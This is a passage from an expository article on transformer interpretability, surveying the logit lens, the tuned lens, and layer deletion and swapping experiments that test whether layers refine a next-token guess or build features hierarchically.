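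This goes further than the refinement account. If nearly everything in the vector were a prediction, there would be little room for information such as "report is the subject", which helps to choose the next word but doesn't resemble one. The post warns that the activations probably contain information that a ranking of tokens cannot show, and later work has confirmed this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a newer method, the Jacobian lens, which identifies concepts in the middle layers by their influence on later output instead of treating them as next-token guesses. Even the logit lens and its variants can reveal more than the model's eventual answer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work in which they revealed facts that a model had been instructed to keep secret.

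nostalgebraist also explained why the lens works at all, since a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same output. One reason is the residual stream, in which a direction that means "Paris" at one layer tends to keep that meaning at the next unless training finds a reason to change it. The other is weight decay. Its penalty grows with the square of each weight, so it favours many small changes over one large one. If a single layer needs a weight of 1 to make some change, the penalty is 1. If ten layers each make a tenth of it with a weight of 0.1, the total penalty is 10 × 0.01, or 0.1.

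If this is right, smooth convergence is partly a product of the architecture and the training recipe, as are the small updates in late layers. As nostalgebraist pointed out, the explanation also makes it harder to understand why the input is lost so abruptly.

### What happened to the input

Part of the answer is that KL divergence is not a distance, as two commenters, Gurkenglas and algon33, pointed out. It changes if the two distributions are swapped, so a large drop in divergence from the output is weak evidence of how far the vector has moved from the input. They suggested measuring divergence from the input as well.

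The first measurement could be misleading. Before layer 1, the lens put nearly all its probability on the input token and almost none on the likely next tokens, and the divergence from the final prediction was well over 30. A reading that spread its probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens would have a divergence of at most about 16, whatever the final prediction was. The first layer could therefore seem to bring the reading much closer to the output just by spreading its probability more evenly.

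nostalgebraist ran the new comparison and added a correction to the post. There was still a fast change after the first layer, but a far smaller one. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,000. The first "plasma" was strikingly well preserved. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers keep rare or surprising tokens available for copying, but "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3 abstract did not fit the pattern. The first, second and third commas in the same passage also had very different ranks, so context matters as well as the token.

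GPT-2's design accounts for some of the remaining jump. It uses one matrix both to turn input tokens into vectors and, transposed, to turn the last vector into scores. Before layer 1, the lens therefore compares a token's vector with the same table it came from, and returns the input token. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that training shapes such a shared matrix mainly for its output role. They compared two versions of OLMo-1B, one with a shared matrix and one with separate input and output matrices. After a linear alignment, the shared matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the separate output matrix and 0.53 with the separate input matrix. Many larger recent models, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, use separate matrices, so the lens won't necessarily return the input token even before layer 1.

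Another commenter on the post had a simpler explanation. The vector reflects a single token before the first layer, and the first attention step brings in hundreds of words of context, so the largest change should come at that step.

The input is not lost. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, for almost all weights, two different prompts never produce the same final vector at the last position, and that ordinary training does not change this. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the conditions of the proof hold for GPT-2. Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered exact prompts from internal vectors, using a program that works from left to right and tries tokens at each position until one reproduces the recorded vector.

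The theorem applies to any difference between vectors, however small, so it does not show that later layers can use what remains of the input. An older experiment suggests that the token's identity becomes less prominent in the vector. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained their own left-to-right model and, at each layer, sorted the vectors of common tokens into 10,000 clusters. With each layer, a vector's cluster revealed less about the current token and more about the next one. Clustering ignores fine differences between vectors, so the prompt could still be fully recoverable.

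### Directions the lens barely reads

Copying "plasma" requires more than a trace of the word, because a later layer has to find and use it. One commenter proposed that the model might store the input in parts of the vector that hardly affect the output, like the third number in the toy model. nostalgebraist doubted this, because a model that has to fit 50,257 tokens into 1,600 dimensions can hardly leave any dimension unused.

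Later work on other models supports the commenter. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) used a matrix decomposition to find the 5% of directions in which changing the vector affects the token scores least. The logit lens is most likely to miss information in these "dark" directions. In Meta's Llama 2 models, removing the components along them damaged the predictions, mostly because the models use them to mark the first token as the place where attention heads put attention they don't need elsewhere.

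Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, tested whether the same directions matter for copying. They gave models 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 again. Models normally predict the repeated tokens almost perfectly. The researchers swapped the dark part of the vectors between sequences, over four consecutive layers at a time, leaving the first token alone. In Qwen3-8B, copying accuracy fell by up to 95%. As a control, they swapped other directions, chosen to do the same damage to predictions on ordinary text, and copying remained largely intact. The effect was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B.

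Nobody has run this test on GPT-2's "plasma", but it makes a late retrieval easier to understand. The word could be present in the middle layers, in directions that barely affect the scores, until an upper layer copies it into directions that the unembedding uses. If so, its absence from the middle readings isn't evidence that the model hadn't yet detected the repetition. The test result also counts against the idea that the whole vector is a prediction, at least in Qwen3-8B.

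### Models on which the lens fails

A few months before nostalgebraist's post, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, applied nearly the same technique to BERT and related models. In most of them, the output layer recovered over 80% of the input sentence's tokens from the intermediate layers, although BERT-large did worse. The difference from GPT-2 is partly due to training, because BERT learns to predict the token at the current position and GPT-2 learns to predict the next one.

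That difference cannot explain the results for BLOOM, a multilingual model, or OPT 125M, a small model from Meta. Both predict the next token, as GPT-2 does, yet Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of these models' layers, the lens's top token is often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-2 turns its input into a prediction immediately, while BLOOM keeps the input through most of its layers. The lens may instead be picking up different kinds of information in different models, in which case the "predictive space" conjecture is based on a peculiarity of GPT-2.

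On one passage, the logit lens gave nothing interpretable below layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, which belongs to an open-source replication of GPT-3. nostalgebraist had already had trouble with the GPT-Neo family in 2021 and tried a variant of the lens that passes the intermediate vector through the model's last layer before the unembedding, but this helped only partly.

Belrose and colleagues suggest several causes. A few dimensions of the residual stream have very high variance and are spread unevenly across layers, so the unembedding may receive values far outside the range it was trained on. Even without those dimensions, the statistics of the vectors differ more the further apart the layers are, and they often change sharply at the last layer. A direction may therefore have a different meaning in the middle layers than in the final ones.

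The third cause is the assumption that the remaining layers add nothing. If their additions do not average out to zero, leaving them out distorts every reading in the same way. Suppose layer 3 of the toy model added (0, 1) to every state. From the state (1, 1), the model would give "Paris" a probability of 0.58, while the lens would still show 0.38. The lens's probability for "Paris" would be too low in every other sentence too.

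### Why a biased reading is not a belief

Belrose and colleagues measured this kind of error. Across a large body of text, they averaged the probability the lens gives each token, did the same for the final layer, and calculated the KL divergence between the two averages. The divergence was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. On the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M differ from those of Pythia 12B, a model about 75 times as large, by only 0.0068 bits. The bias may be smaller in GPT-2, where the lens works better.

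An early layer's lack of information about the context would not produce such a bias. A prediction made without any context could still give each word, such as "the", a probability equal to its frequency in English text, and would be right on average.

The successive distributions from a biased lens do not behave like a belief that the model rationally updates as evidence comes in. Nobody can predict whether new evidence will raise or lower a rational forecaster's estimate on average, because the forecaster would already have adjusted for it. But suppose that at some layer the lens gives "the" an average probability of 1%, and that the final layer gives it 5%, which is also how often the word occurs. Someone who has not read the text can then predict that the probability will rise by an average of four percentage points between that layer and the last.

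When "the" rises in the lens's predictions from one layer to the next, the model may have inferred that the sentence needs an article, or the lens's error may have shrunk because fewer layers remain. The plots cannot distinguish these explanations. The model's intermediate states might also be poor forecasts, but the lens cannot distinguish a poor forecast from a good one that it decodes badly.

Some of GPT-2's early "nonsense" may have the same origin. nostalgebraist noticed that the lowest layers often produce odd words such as "Garland" instead of the common words one would guess without context. Gupta and colleagues found that in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B, the logit lens gives frequent words far too little probability. Its top guesses there are mostly tokens outside the thousand most common, as would be 98% of tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's. When they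 used a learned correction for each layer, the top guesses were mostly common words.

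## The tuned lens and the case that layers revise an early guess

Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens, which repairs the logit lens by learning a separate correction for each layer. They used it to argue that transformers refine a prediction of the next token from layer to layer. Gupta and colleagues then used it to find out what the earliest predictions are. Both arguments depend on how much of the lens's output comes from the model and how much from the correction.

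### A correction for each layer

The correction has two parts. A constant offset b stands in for what the remaining layers add on average, and a matrix A converts an intermediate layer's directions into those that the unembedding expects. With lens(h) for the logit lens, the tuned lens is

tuned(h) = lens(hA + b)

In the toy model from the previous section, the logit lens's top token for the state (2, 0) was "the". When layer 1 wrote the two numbers in the opposite order, as (0, 2), the top token was "Paris" instead. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) swaps the numbers back, so

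(0, 2)A = (2, 0)

and the top token is "the" again. The offset repairs the other fault. If layer 3 adds (0, 1) to every state, then b = (0, 1) turns the state (1, 1) into (1, 2), and the lens gives "Paris" 0.58, as the model does, instead of 0.38.

In a real model, A and b have to be learned. Belrose and colleagues run text through the model with its weights fixed and adjust A and b to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the reading. They begin with the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, so training starts from the logit lens. Because the target is the model's own output rather than the actual next word, learning facts about language that the model lacks does not reduce the divergence. Any linear shortcut to the final answer does reduce it, so the lens can skip past intermediate results.

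The tuned lens gives plausible continuations on the passage where the logit lens gave nothing interpretable below layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. Its average predictions are also much less biased than the logit lens's, and it predicts text better in models of up to 20 billion parameters. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports how often each lens's top token was the actual next token in a 12-layer model, over about 205,000 tokens. The table shows the results for some of the layers.

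| Reading taken after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token vectors only | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Layer 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 5 | 5.9% | 12.6% |
| Layer 8 | 17.0% | 24.6% |
| Layer 10 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| Layer 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Accuracy rises at every layer, slowly up to layer 5 and much faster after that. In the same data, the shares of tokens that the tuned lens first gets right at each layer add up to about 47%, but only 39% are right at the end. So for about 8% of tokens, a correct guess appears at some layer and later layers move away from it.

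The tuned lens does not always improve on the logit lens. *LatentLens* (2026) tested it on four language models that also take in images, at the positions that hold pieces of an image instead of words. The share of interpretable readings was lower with the tuned lens than with the logit lens in three of the models, and 1.8 percentage points higher in the fourth.

### Would a hierarchical model look the same?

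Blaine, who works in research communications at the AI company Noeon Research, objected in a forum comment that readings that improve from layer to layer are weak evidence for refinement. In an image network that builds curves from lines and faces from curves, a classifier trained on the face layer will be more accurate than one trained on the line layer, even though the line layer contains no early guess at the answer. Showing refinement would require a single lens that works at every layer, because only then would the same prediction have to be present throughout in the same format.

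Belrose and colleagues had run something close to this test. They applied the lens trained for each layer of Pythia 12B to the other layers and measured how much worse it predicted. The penalty was small for neighbouring layers and grew with distance. It also tended to be smaller when the two layers' vectors had more similar covariances, with a rank correlation of −0.78. Blaine found this suggestive but not compelling. The architecture alone would produce some of this pattern, because the residual stream carries most of each vector unchanged into the next layer. A probe for plural nouns should transfer to the next layer just as well, but that would not be evidence that the model is refining a guess.

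A learned lens could also pick up patterns that the model doesn't use. Belrose and colleagues checked this with a causal intervention. They searched for the direction in the residual stream whose removal changes the lens's output most, then repeated the search among directions at right angles to those already found. They removed a direction by setting the vector's component along it to the dataset average, because setting it to zero could give the model a vector unlike any it normally processes. Then they removed the same directions during the model's forward pass. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model.

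They also tested whether changing the vector affects the lens's reading and the model's output in the same way. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the vector's components along the ten most influential directions with values from another text. If this made "dog" more likely in the lens's reading, it should also make "dog" more likely in the model's output. The changes agreed better at later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. So the tuned lens reads directions that the model uses. But a later layer might use one of these directions as an input to further computation rather than as a guess to correct, and removing it would still change the output.

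Prediction depth, another measure built on the lens, is the number of layers after which the top token no longer changes. Belrose and colleagues used 143 saved versions of Pythia 12B to compare each question's prediction depth with how long the model took in training to settle on its answer. The correlation was positive on all 11 tasks they report, from 0.16 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another to 0.66 on questions about everyday physical situations. Questions that take longer to learn also tend to take more layers. This would happen if the model corrects its guess over more layers when the question is hard, but also if hard questions need features that only the upper layers compute.

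### Refinement as a step down the loss

A definition of refinement that does not need a trained lens comes from work on image classifiers. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, studied ResNets, the networks that made residual connections popular. They start from the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. For a language model it is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct next token. Let L(h) be the loss if the model made its prediction directly from the vector h, and let g be the gradient of L at h, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. For a small addition F,

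L(h + F) ≈ L(h) + F·g

where F·g is the inner product: multiply the two vectors number by number and add the results. Applying this at each layer from i upward gives

L(h_last) ≈ L(h_i) + Σ F_j·g_j

Training reduces the left side, so it tends to make the terms of the sum negative. To first order, layer j refines the prediction if its term, F_j·g_j, is negative.

In the toy model, suppose the correct word is "Paris". After layer 1, at the state (2, 0), "Paris" has a probability of about 0.107, a loss of 2.24. The gradient there is (0.79, −0.84), since raising the first number favours "the" and raising the second favours "Paris". Layer 2 adds (−1, 1), so

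F·g = −0.79 − 0.84 = −1.63

Layer 2 therefore refines the prediction. The loss actually falls by 1.28, less than 1.63, because the approximation is accurate only for small steps.

In Jastrzębski and colleagues' image networks, the cosine between each block's addition and the gradient was consistently negative, most strongly in the upper blocks. In two of the four networks, the first block added a vector up to twice as long as the one it received, and removing that block ruined the predictions. Higher blocks made small changes that mostly corrected narrow misclassifications. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that the lower blocks learn new representations while the upper ones refine them, so a single network can fit both accounts.

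If the upper blocks refine a guess, it should be possible to run one of them again. Jastrzębski and colleagues applied the last block of a trained network 20 more times, with its output scaled down. Accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, though there were only about 51 such images. A network whose upper blocks all shared the same weights trained badly until the researchers gave each repetition its own normalisation settings. The upper blocks do similar work, but they are not interchangeable.

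Belrose and colleagues repeated the gradient test on Pythia 6.9B with about 16 million tokens. At each of the model's 32 layers, the cosine between what the layer added and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time. The cosine never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude, but random vectors of the same dimension have a cosine below −0.0006 only 5% of the time.

This supports refinement less than it seems to. Each measurement covered a whole sequence of 2,048 tokens, so a layer could raise the loss at many positions and still have a negative cosine overall. Also, with a cosine of −0.05, only 0.25% of the addition's squared length lies along the gradient. The rest has no first-order effect on the loss, and much of it could encode features that later layers need. For example, a layer that mainly encodes "report is the subject" but also makes verbs slightly more likely would still have a negative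 cosine.

*Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (Brothers, Tien and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 XL on 330 English idioms with the last word removed, using the logit lens to measure the loss on the missing word after each of the model's 48 layers. The median loss fell at nearly every layer, even for the idioms that the model went on to complete wrongly. The refinement account predicts this pattern, and the logit lens works fairly well on GPT-2 XL. Blaine's objection applies here too, because a falling loss does not show whether the layers are revising an early guess or building up the information needed to make one.

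### Common words first

To find out what the early guesses consist of, Gupta and colleagues applied tuned lenses to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They fed the models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and sorted each layer's top token by how common it is. The ten most common tokens, mainly punctuation and words such as "the", make up about a quarter of the text. In Pythia-6.9B, one of these ten was the top guess more than 75% of the time after the first layer, but only 33% of the time in the final prediction.

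Later layers replaced about 80% of these guesses. If the first layer's top token was not among the 1,000 most common tokens, they replaced it almost every time. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". Without context, the best guess is a common word, and as attention brings in context, the model replaces it with a word that fits.

Gupta and colleagues also recorded the layer at which the model's eventual prediction first became the top token. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each, this happened near layer 5 on average for determiners such as "the", and near layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Some of this gap follows from the first result, because an early reading that is nearly always a common function word will be right whenever the final prediction is that word. They also measured when the final prediction became the top token for the last time,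 and found a similar order. This measure ignores the early appearances of words that drop from the top and return later, but it still counts a default guess that turns out to be correct.

The results for facts are harder to explain this way, because names are rarely default guesses. When Pythia-6.9B correctly gave a three-token answer, such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction at about layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12. Once "New York" is in the input, "City" takes little further computation to predict. Single-token answers took about 15 layers. When the model answered incorrectly, however, the first token of a long answer took no more layers than a short answer.

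### Multiple-choice questions in two phases

Gupta and colleagues found a different progression on questions with fixed options. They gave the models four worked examples, followed by either an exam question with options A to D or a film review to label "positive" or "negative". In roughly the first half of the layers, the valid options rose to the top of the lens's ranking. In the second half, they changed order until one settled in first place. In Pythia-6.9B, "positive" ranked above "negative" on average until the last layer, regardless of the review.

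A patching experiment tested this without the lens. The researchers ran the model on a film review, copied the vector at the last position after some layer, and put it in the same place while the model answered an exam question. When they did this in early layers, the model still answered A, B, C or D, but in later layers it answered "positive" or "negative". In three of the four models, this switch happened near the layer at which the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options on top. In Llama 3 8B the two layers were further apart, because the lens still ranked words such as "neutral" among the top options after the vector evidently encoded the task.

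This shows that the lens can predict something about how most of these models behave, but it is less clear that it shows refinement. After an early patch, the exam question is still present at the earlier positions, so attention in the remaining layers can bring it back to the last position. After a late patch, too few layers are left to do so. The experiment therefore locates the point where information about the task has reached the last position. Narrowing the options before choosing one does look like refining a guess, but a model that first computes what kind of answer is needed, and then uses that to find the answer, is composing two steps.

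### Where the common words come from

The evidence that models begin by guessing common words depends on the tuned lens, and its training could produce the same result from nothing. Suppose that the vectors at some layer contained no information about the text. The lens could then do no better than return one fixed distribution q every time. If p̄ is the average of the model's final distributions, the average KL divergence is

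constant − Σ p̄ log q

which is smallest when q = p̄. The best fixed reading is the average prediction, and its top token is a comma or "the". A researcher would see an early guess of common words from a layer that contained no guess at all. The logit lens, which has no such training, does not show these common words.

Gupta and colleagues reply that the tuned lens does not inflate common words, because its average probability for each token matches the final layer's at every depth they plot. But a lens that always returned p̄ would match perfectly. They also point out that they trained the lens the same way for every layer, yet common words dominate only at the bottom. This would also happen if the objection were right, because the higher layers contain context that the lens can use.

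KL divergence gives common tokens more weight, so the lens might have learned to decode those well and the rest badly. In their most direct test of this, Gupta and colleagues trained new lenses in which "the" contributed a thousandth as much to the loss as before, about as much as a token outside the 100 most common. In Pythia-6.9B, "the" was still the second most frequent top guess in the early layers, as it had been with the normal lens.

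This answer is weaker than it would be if the lens could set each token's probability separately. In that case, a lens with no information to go on would have cut the probability of "the" about a thousandfold, and some other common token would have taken its place. But the lens has to work through the model's fixed unembedding, which scores about 50,000 tokens using 4,096 numbers. If common words share a direction there, a lens that raises "of" and "and" will raise "the" as well.

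There is evidence for such a direction in older models. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, studied a fixed vector that GPT-2 and BERT add during the normalisation just before the unembedding. This vector pushes every prediction toward common words. When they removed it from the smallest GPT-2, the divergence between the model's average predictions and actual word frequencies rose from 0.14 to 0.83. In GPT-2 XL it rose only to 0.17, so larger models rely on this vector less. In BERT-base, the last layer's output vectors barely point in the common-word direction, with an average cosine of 0.08 in magnitude.

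Any lens that keeps the final normalisation inherits this push. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a 2026 forum post by a self-described beginner, measured its effect in the smallest GPT-2. At the lowest layer, the logit lens gave the model's eventual prediction a median rank of 43, compared with 910 when the push was subtracted.

The thousandfold cut therefore rules out one version of the objection, that the lens returns "the" only because "the" was so common in its training data. But the cut covers only one token, and the guess could still come from the unembedding together with the other common words. Reducing the weight of all the common tokens at once would be a stricter test. So would training the same lens on vectors shuffled between passages, which would show how much of the pattern remains when the vectors carry no information about the text.

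Other results suggest that the first layer does contain a modest guess. When the first-layer guess is one of the ten most common tokens, it matches the final prediction about a fifth of the time. A lens that always returned the same token would probably do worse, since all ten together make up only a third of Pythia-6.9B's final predictions. In *Darkness Visible*'s 12-layer model, the tuned lens was right 3.5% of the time before the first layer and 9.0% after it. Always guessing "the" would be right roughly 3.5% of the time.

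*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) found an early guess without using a tuned lens. A bigram prediction guesses the next token from the current token alone, such as "the" after "of". The study searched models for a small set of weights that could make these predictions, and the largest share of these weights was in the first layer's feed-forward step. Removing the set from fully trained models badly damaged their performance. But the search found the same concentration in untrained models, so the location may partly reflect how the search works.

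Most plausibly, the first layer turns each token into a rough prediction of what usually follows it, and the lens fills in common words where that prediction carries little information. This reading weakens the claim that later layers refine a guess more than the claim that early layers make one. Gupta and colleagues count a guess as overturned whenever the top token changes, however low its probability was. If "the" is the top token at 5% and the model ends on "plasma", the later layers have supplied a missing answer more than they have corrected a mistake, and they could have built that answer from features.

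### Layers that partly undo the layer below

Evidence of revision also comes from work that doesn't use a lens. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vector that each layer adds with the vector that the next layer adds. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the two often point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2 over 100,000 tokens. Layers further apart don't show this opposition. The opposition between adjacent layers is strongest in the lower two-thirds of the stack and develops during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training and visible after 21%.

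To test whether each layer responds to the one below it, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the lower layer's addition from zero to twice its normal size. The larger the addition, the more the next layer opposed it. When they removed the addition entirely, the next layer often added something similar, especially low in the stack. The opposition was also selective, since the next layer almost completely cancelled some of the directions in which the lower layer had written most and strengthened others by about half.

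In Llama 3.1 8B, the corrections are most common at numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on context. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, which has more context, removes those that don't fit. At the "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might erase the first two. They did not test this explanation, and nobody has identified what the cancelled directions mean.

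If they are right, layers do revise guesses, but the guesses are about features of the text, not necessarily about the next token. Neither account describes this well. If each layer only took a small step toward the final prediction, we would not expect the next layer to erase what it wrote. A strict hierarchy would keep a feature at least until other layers had built on it. The pattern is also absent from GPT-2, the model whose readings first suggested that layers refine a prediction, so the smooth convergence of those readings must have another cause.

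## What breaks when layers are skipped or swapped

We can compare the two accounts without a lens by deleting a layer from a trained model and running what remains. If the model builds meaning hierarchically, its predictions should collapse, whereas if it refines guesses, they should get only slightly worse.

The three-layer toy model shows that skipping or swapping layers can matter more when one layer depends on the output of earlier ones. The state starts at (1, 1), and the layers add (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, 2) in turn, which gives "Paris" a final probability of 0.79. Without layer 2, the final state is (1, 2), and "Paris" still leads with 0.58. Swapping layers 2 and 3 doesn't change the final state, because the order of addition doesn't matter. Now suppose layer 3 adds its vector only when the second number is already at least 1. Without layer 2, the state stays at (2, 0), and "the"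 leads with 0.79. If layers 2 and 3 are swapped instead, layer 3 again adds nothing, and the final state is (1, 1), where "the" and "Paris" tie.

Researchers first tried deleting layers in image networks. Belrose and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which ResNets still worked after losing a layer, while networks without residual connections did not. So some of the robustness comes from the residual stream, which carries the input past the deleted layer. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the test on a transformer, only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer made the model's predictions almost imperceptibly worse.

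### Deleting, swapping and shuffling

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy in picking the top token. The first layer must fall outside that range, because deleting or swapping it left every model spreading its probability over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had the same effect in some models. In the middle of the stack, swaps did less harm than deletions, so a middle layer's contribution is still useful when applied one layer early or late.

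In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) ran the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-large in reverse, in random order, or in parallel. In the parallel version, every middle layer received the same input, and the average of their outputs went to the top layers. Performance declined gradually in each case, and running the layers in the wrong order did less damage than leaving them out. Random order did less damage than reverse order, probably because a shuffle leaves some layers in their original sequence.

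When Sun and colleagues replaced the middle layers with copies of the centre layer, scores soon fell to the level of guessing, far below the scores from skipping those layers. The middle layers therefore share a common format for their inputs and outputs but perform different computations.

Feeding the average of the parallel layers' outputs back through them three times recovered much of the lost performance. This suggests that not every middle layer depends on the one just below it, since otherwise three rounds should have been far too few. But the best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers run in parallel, so there is some dependence between layers, and the chain of dependent layers gets longer as the group grows.

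### Four proposed stages

Skipping or swapping layers does much more damage at the beginning and end of a model than in the middle, so Lad and colleagues suggest that models work in four stages. Their evidence comes from GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5.

| Stage | Proposed work | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detokenization | Join word pieces and nearby words into units | Early attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
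| Feature engineering | Build features of meaning | Probes improve while the lens shows no confident prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Remove unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens become common |

The evidence for the second stage comes from probes trained to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. The probes were most accurate in the middle layers, where the logit lens still spread probability across many tokens. The third stage begins around the midpoint. Neurons that promote tokens are most common about 85% of the way through the layers, and in the last tenth they give way to neurons that suppress tokens.

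Lad and colleagues tested whether neurons work as an ensemble by training probes to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that read a group of promoting neurons did better than probes that read only one, and sometimes better than the model itself. But a probe trained on this one question can combine neurons in ways the model does not. The test of the last stage is more direct. Running a block of five layers from the upper half twice made the final prediction more confident, and repeating layers 80–90% of the way up also improved benchmark scores. Similarly, when Jastrzębski and colleagues reran the last block of image classifiers, the classifiers improved on borderline pictures.

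The first two stages fit the hierarchical account, and the last two fit the refinement account. The deletion results alone support only a division between the ends of the network and the middle, because deleting a layer has little effect in both the second and third stages. The evidence for a boundary between those two stages comes from lenses, probes and counts of neurons. Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer can take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

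### A change halfway up Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues examined more than the final prediction to find out which layers depend on which, mostly in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. They first measured the size of each layer's addition relative to the residual stream it is added to. This relative size is fairly steady in the lower half of the model, drops sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rises again only in the last few layers.

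The direction of the layers' additions changes at the same point. The first layer's addition has a cosine similarity near zero with the residual stream, and the next few layers mostly strengthen what is already there. Through the rest of the lower half, the cosine similarity is mostly negative, which suggests that these layers are erasing content from the stream. It turns positive near the middle and stays positive in the later layers.

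Their layer-skipping test also showed a difference between the two halves of the stack. Skipping a layer in the lower half changed what later layers added, while skipping one in the upper half had little effect on later layers, although it altered the output probabilities about as much. In a second version, they skipped the layer only up to a chosen token and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the upper half then had almost no effect on later layers, apart from a few layers at the very top, and affected predictions much less than skipping layers in the lower half. If "Denise was stuck in a jam" follows this pattern, skipping layer 60 up to "stuck" would change the model's prediction of the word after "stuck" but barely affect its computations at "jam".

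Csordás and colleagues conclude that the upper half of the layers adjusts the current prediction and does not compute results for later tokens to reuse. Logit lens predictions begin to converge on the final prediction at about the layer where the upper half starts.

This doesn't quite fit the refinement account. If layer 60 adds nearly the same vector whether or not layer 50 has run, it isn't correcting layer 50's mistakes. Both layers might still respond to a guess that the lower half of the model left in the residual stream. If they don't, the upper layers look more like an ensemble of shallow networks.

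Particular pairs of layers give clearer evidence of building. Csordás and colleagues subtracted what one layer added from the input of another, leaving everything in between unchanged. For most pairs this had little effect on later tokens, but for a few the effect was strong, and those layers were not always neighbours. Induction heads would be expected to produce such links. In this known mechanism, one attention step marks each position with the token that came before it, and a later step uses the marks to continue a repeated phrase.

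### How much follows from addition alone

Most of these measurements come from ten problems in GSM8K, a dataset of primary-school maths. Some late layers may matter only rarely, so Csordás and colleagues report the largest effect across problems and positions, but ten problems give few chances to detect those rare cases.

The growth of the residual stream also weakens the effect of skipping a late layer. Suppose every layer added a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others. After l layers the stream would have length √l, so removing the latest addition would change the next layer's input by 1/√l of its length, or 32% at layer 10 and 13% at layer 60. A late layer also has fewer layers above it in which attention could carry its output to later tokens. Both effects are gradual, so neither explains an abrupt change near the middle, where 40 layers remain.

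Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, worked out how similar the layers' vectors would look from addition alone. Their score estimates how many distinct states the stream passes through:

D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k))

Here L is the number of layers, ρ(k) is the average similarity between vectors k layers apart, and the sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1. D would be 1 if all the layers held the same vector, and L if their vectors were unrelated. But if the layers' additions are equal in size and unrelated to one another, D is 2L/(L + 1), which is below 2 however many layers there are, so an 80-layer model whose layers all did completely different work would have a D of 1.98.

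Gahtan and colleagues measured sixteen models, and fifteen scored 20–44% below this reference value, largely because the additions made by different layers are correlated. They warn against treating a low score as evidence that a model leaves layers unused. The same caution applies to the high similarity that Sun and colleagues found between distant middle layers in Llama 2.

### Replications in other models

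The pattern holds in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, and more weakly in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. But in Qwen 3 32B, the lower layers hardly build on one another's results from earlier tokens, and a single higher layer collects features from many of the layers below it.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) runs the tests on Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. It compares the relative depth at which the cosine turns positive with two points at which the logit lens approaches the final prediction. The table gives the results for the chat versions on GSM8K.

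| Model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | Lens divergence falls below half its maximum | Over 30% of the top five tokens match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

Measured by cosine, the change comes at a similar relative depth in all four, well above the middle. It comes even higher by the lens measures, so in Qwen 2.5 the cosine change and the convergence of the prediction are separate events. Training for long written reasoning did not move these points upward. Hu and colleagues describe their measures as somewhat unstable, and in one small reasoning model the divergence measure placed the change at layer 1.

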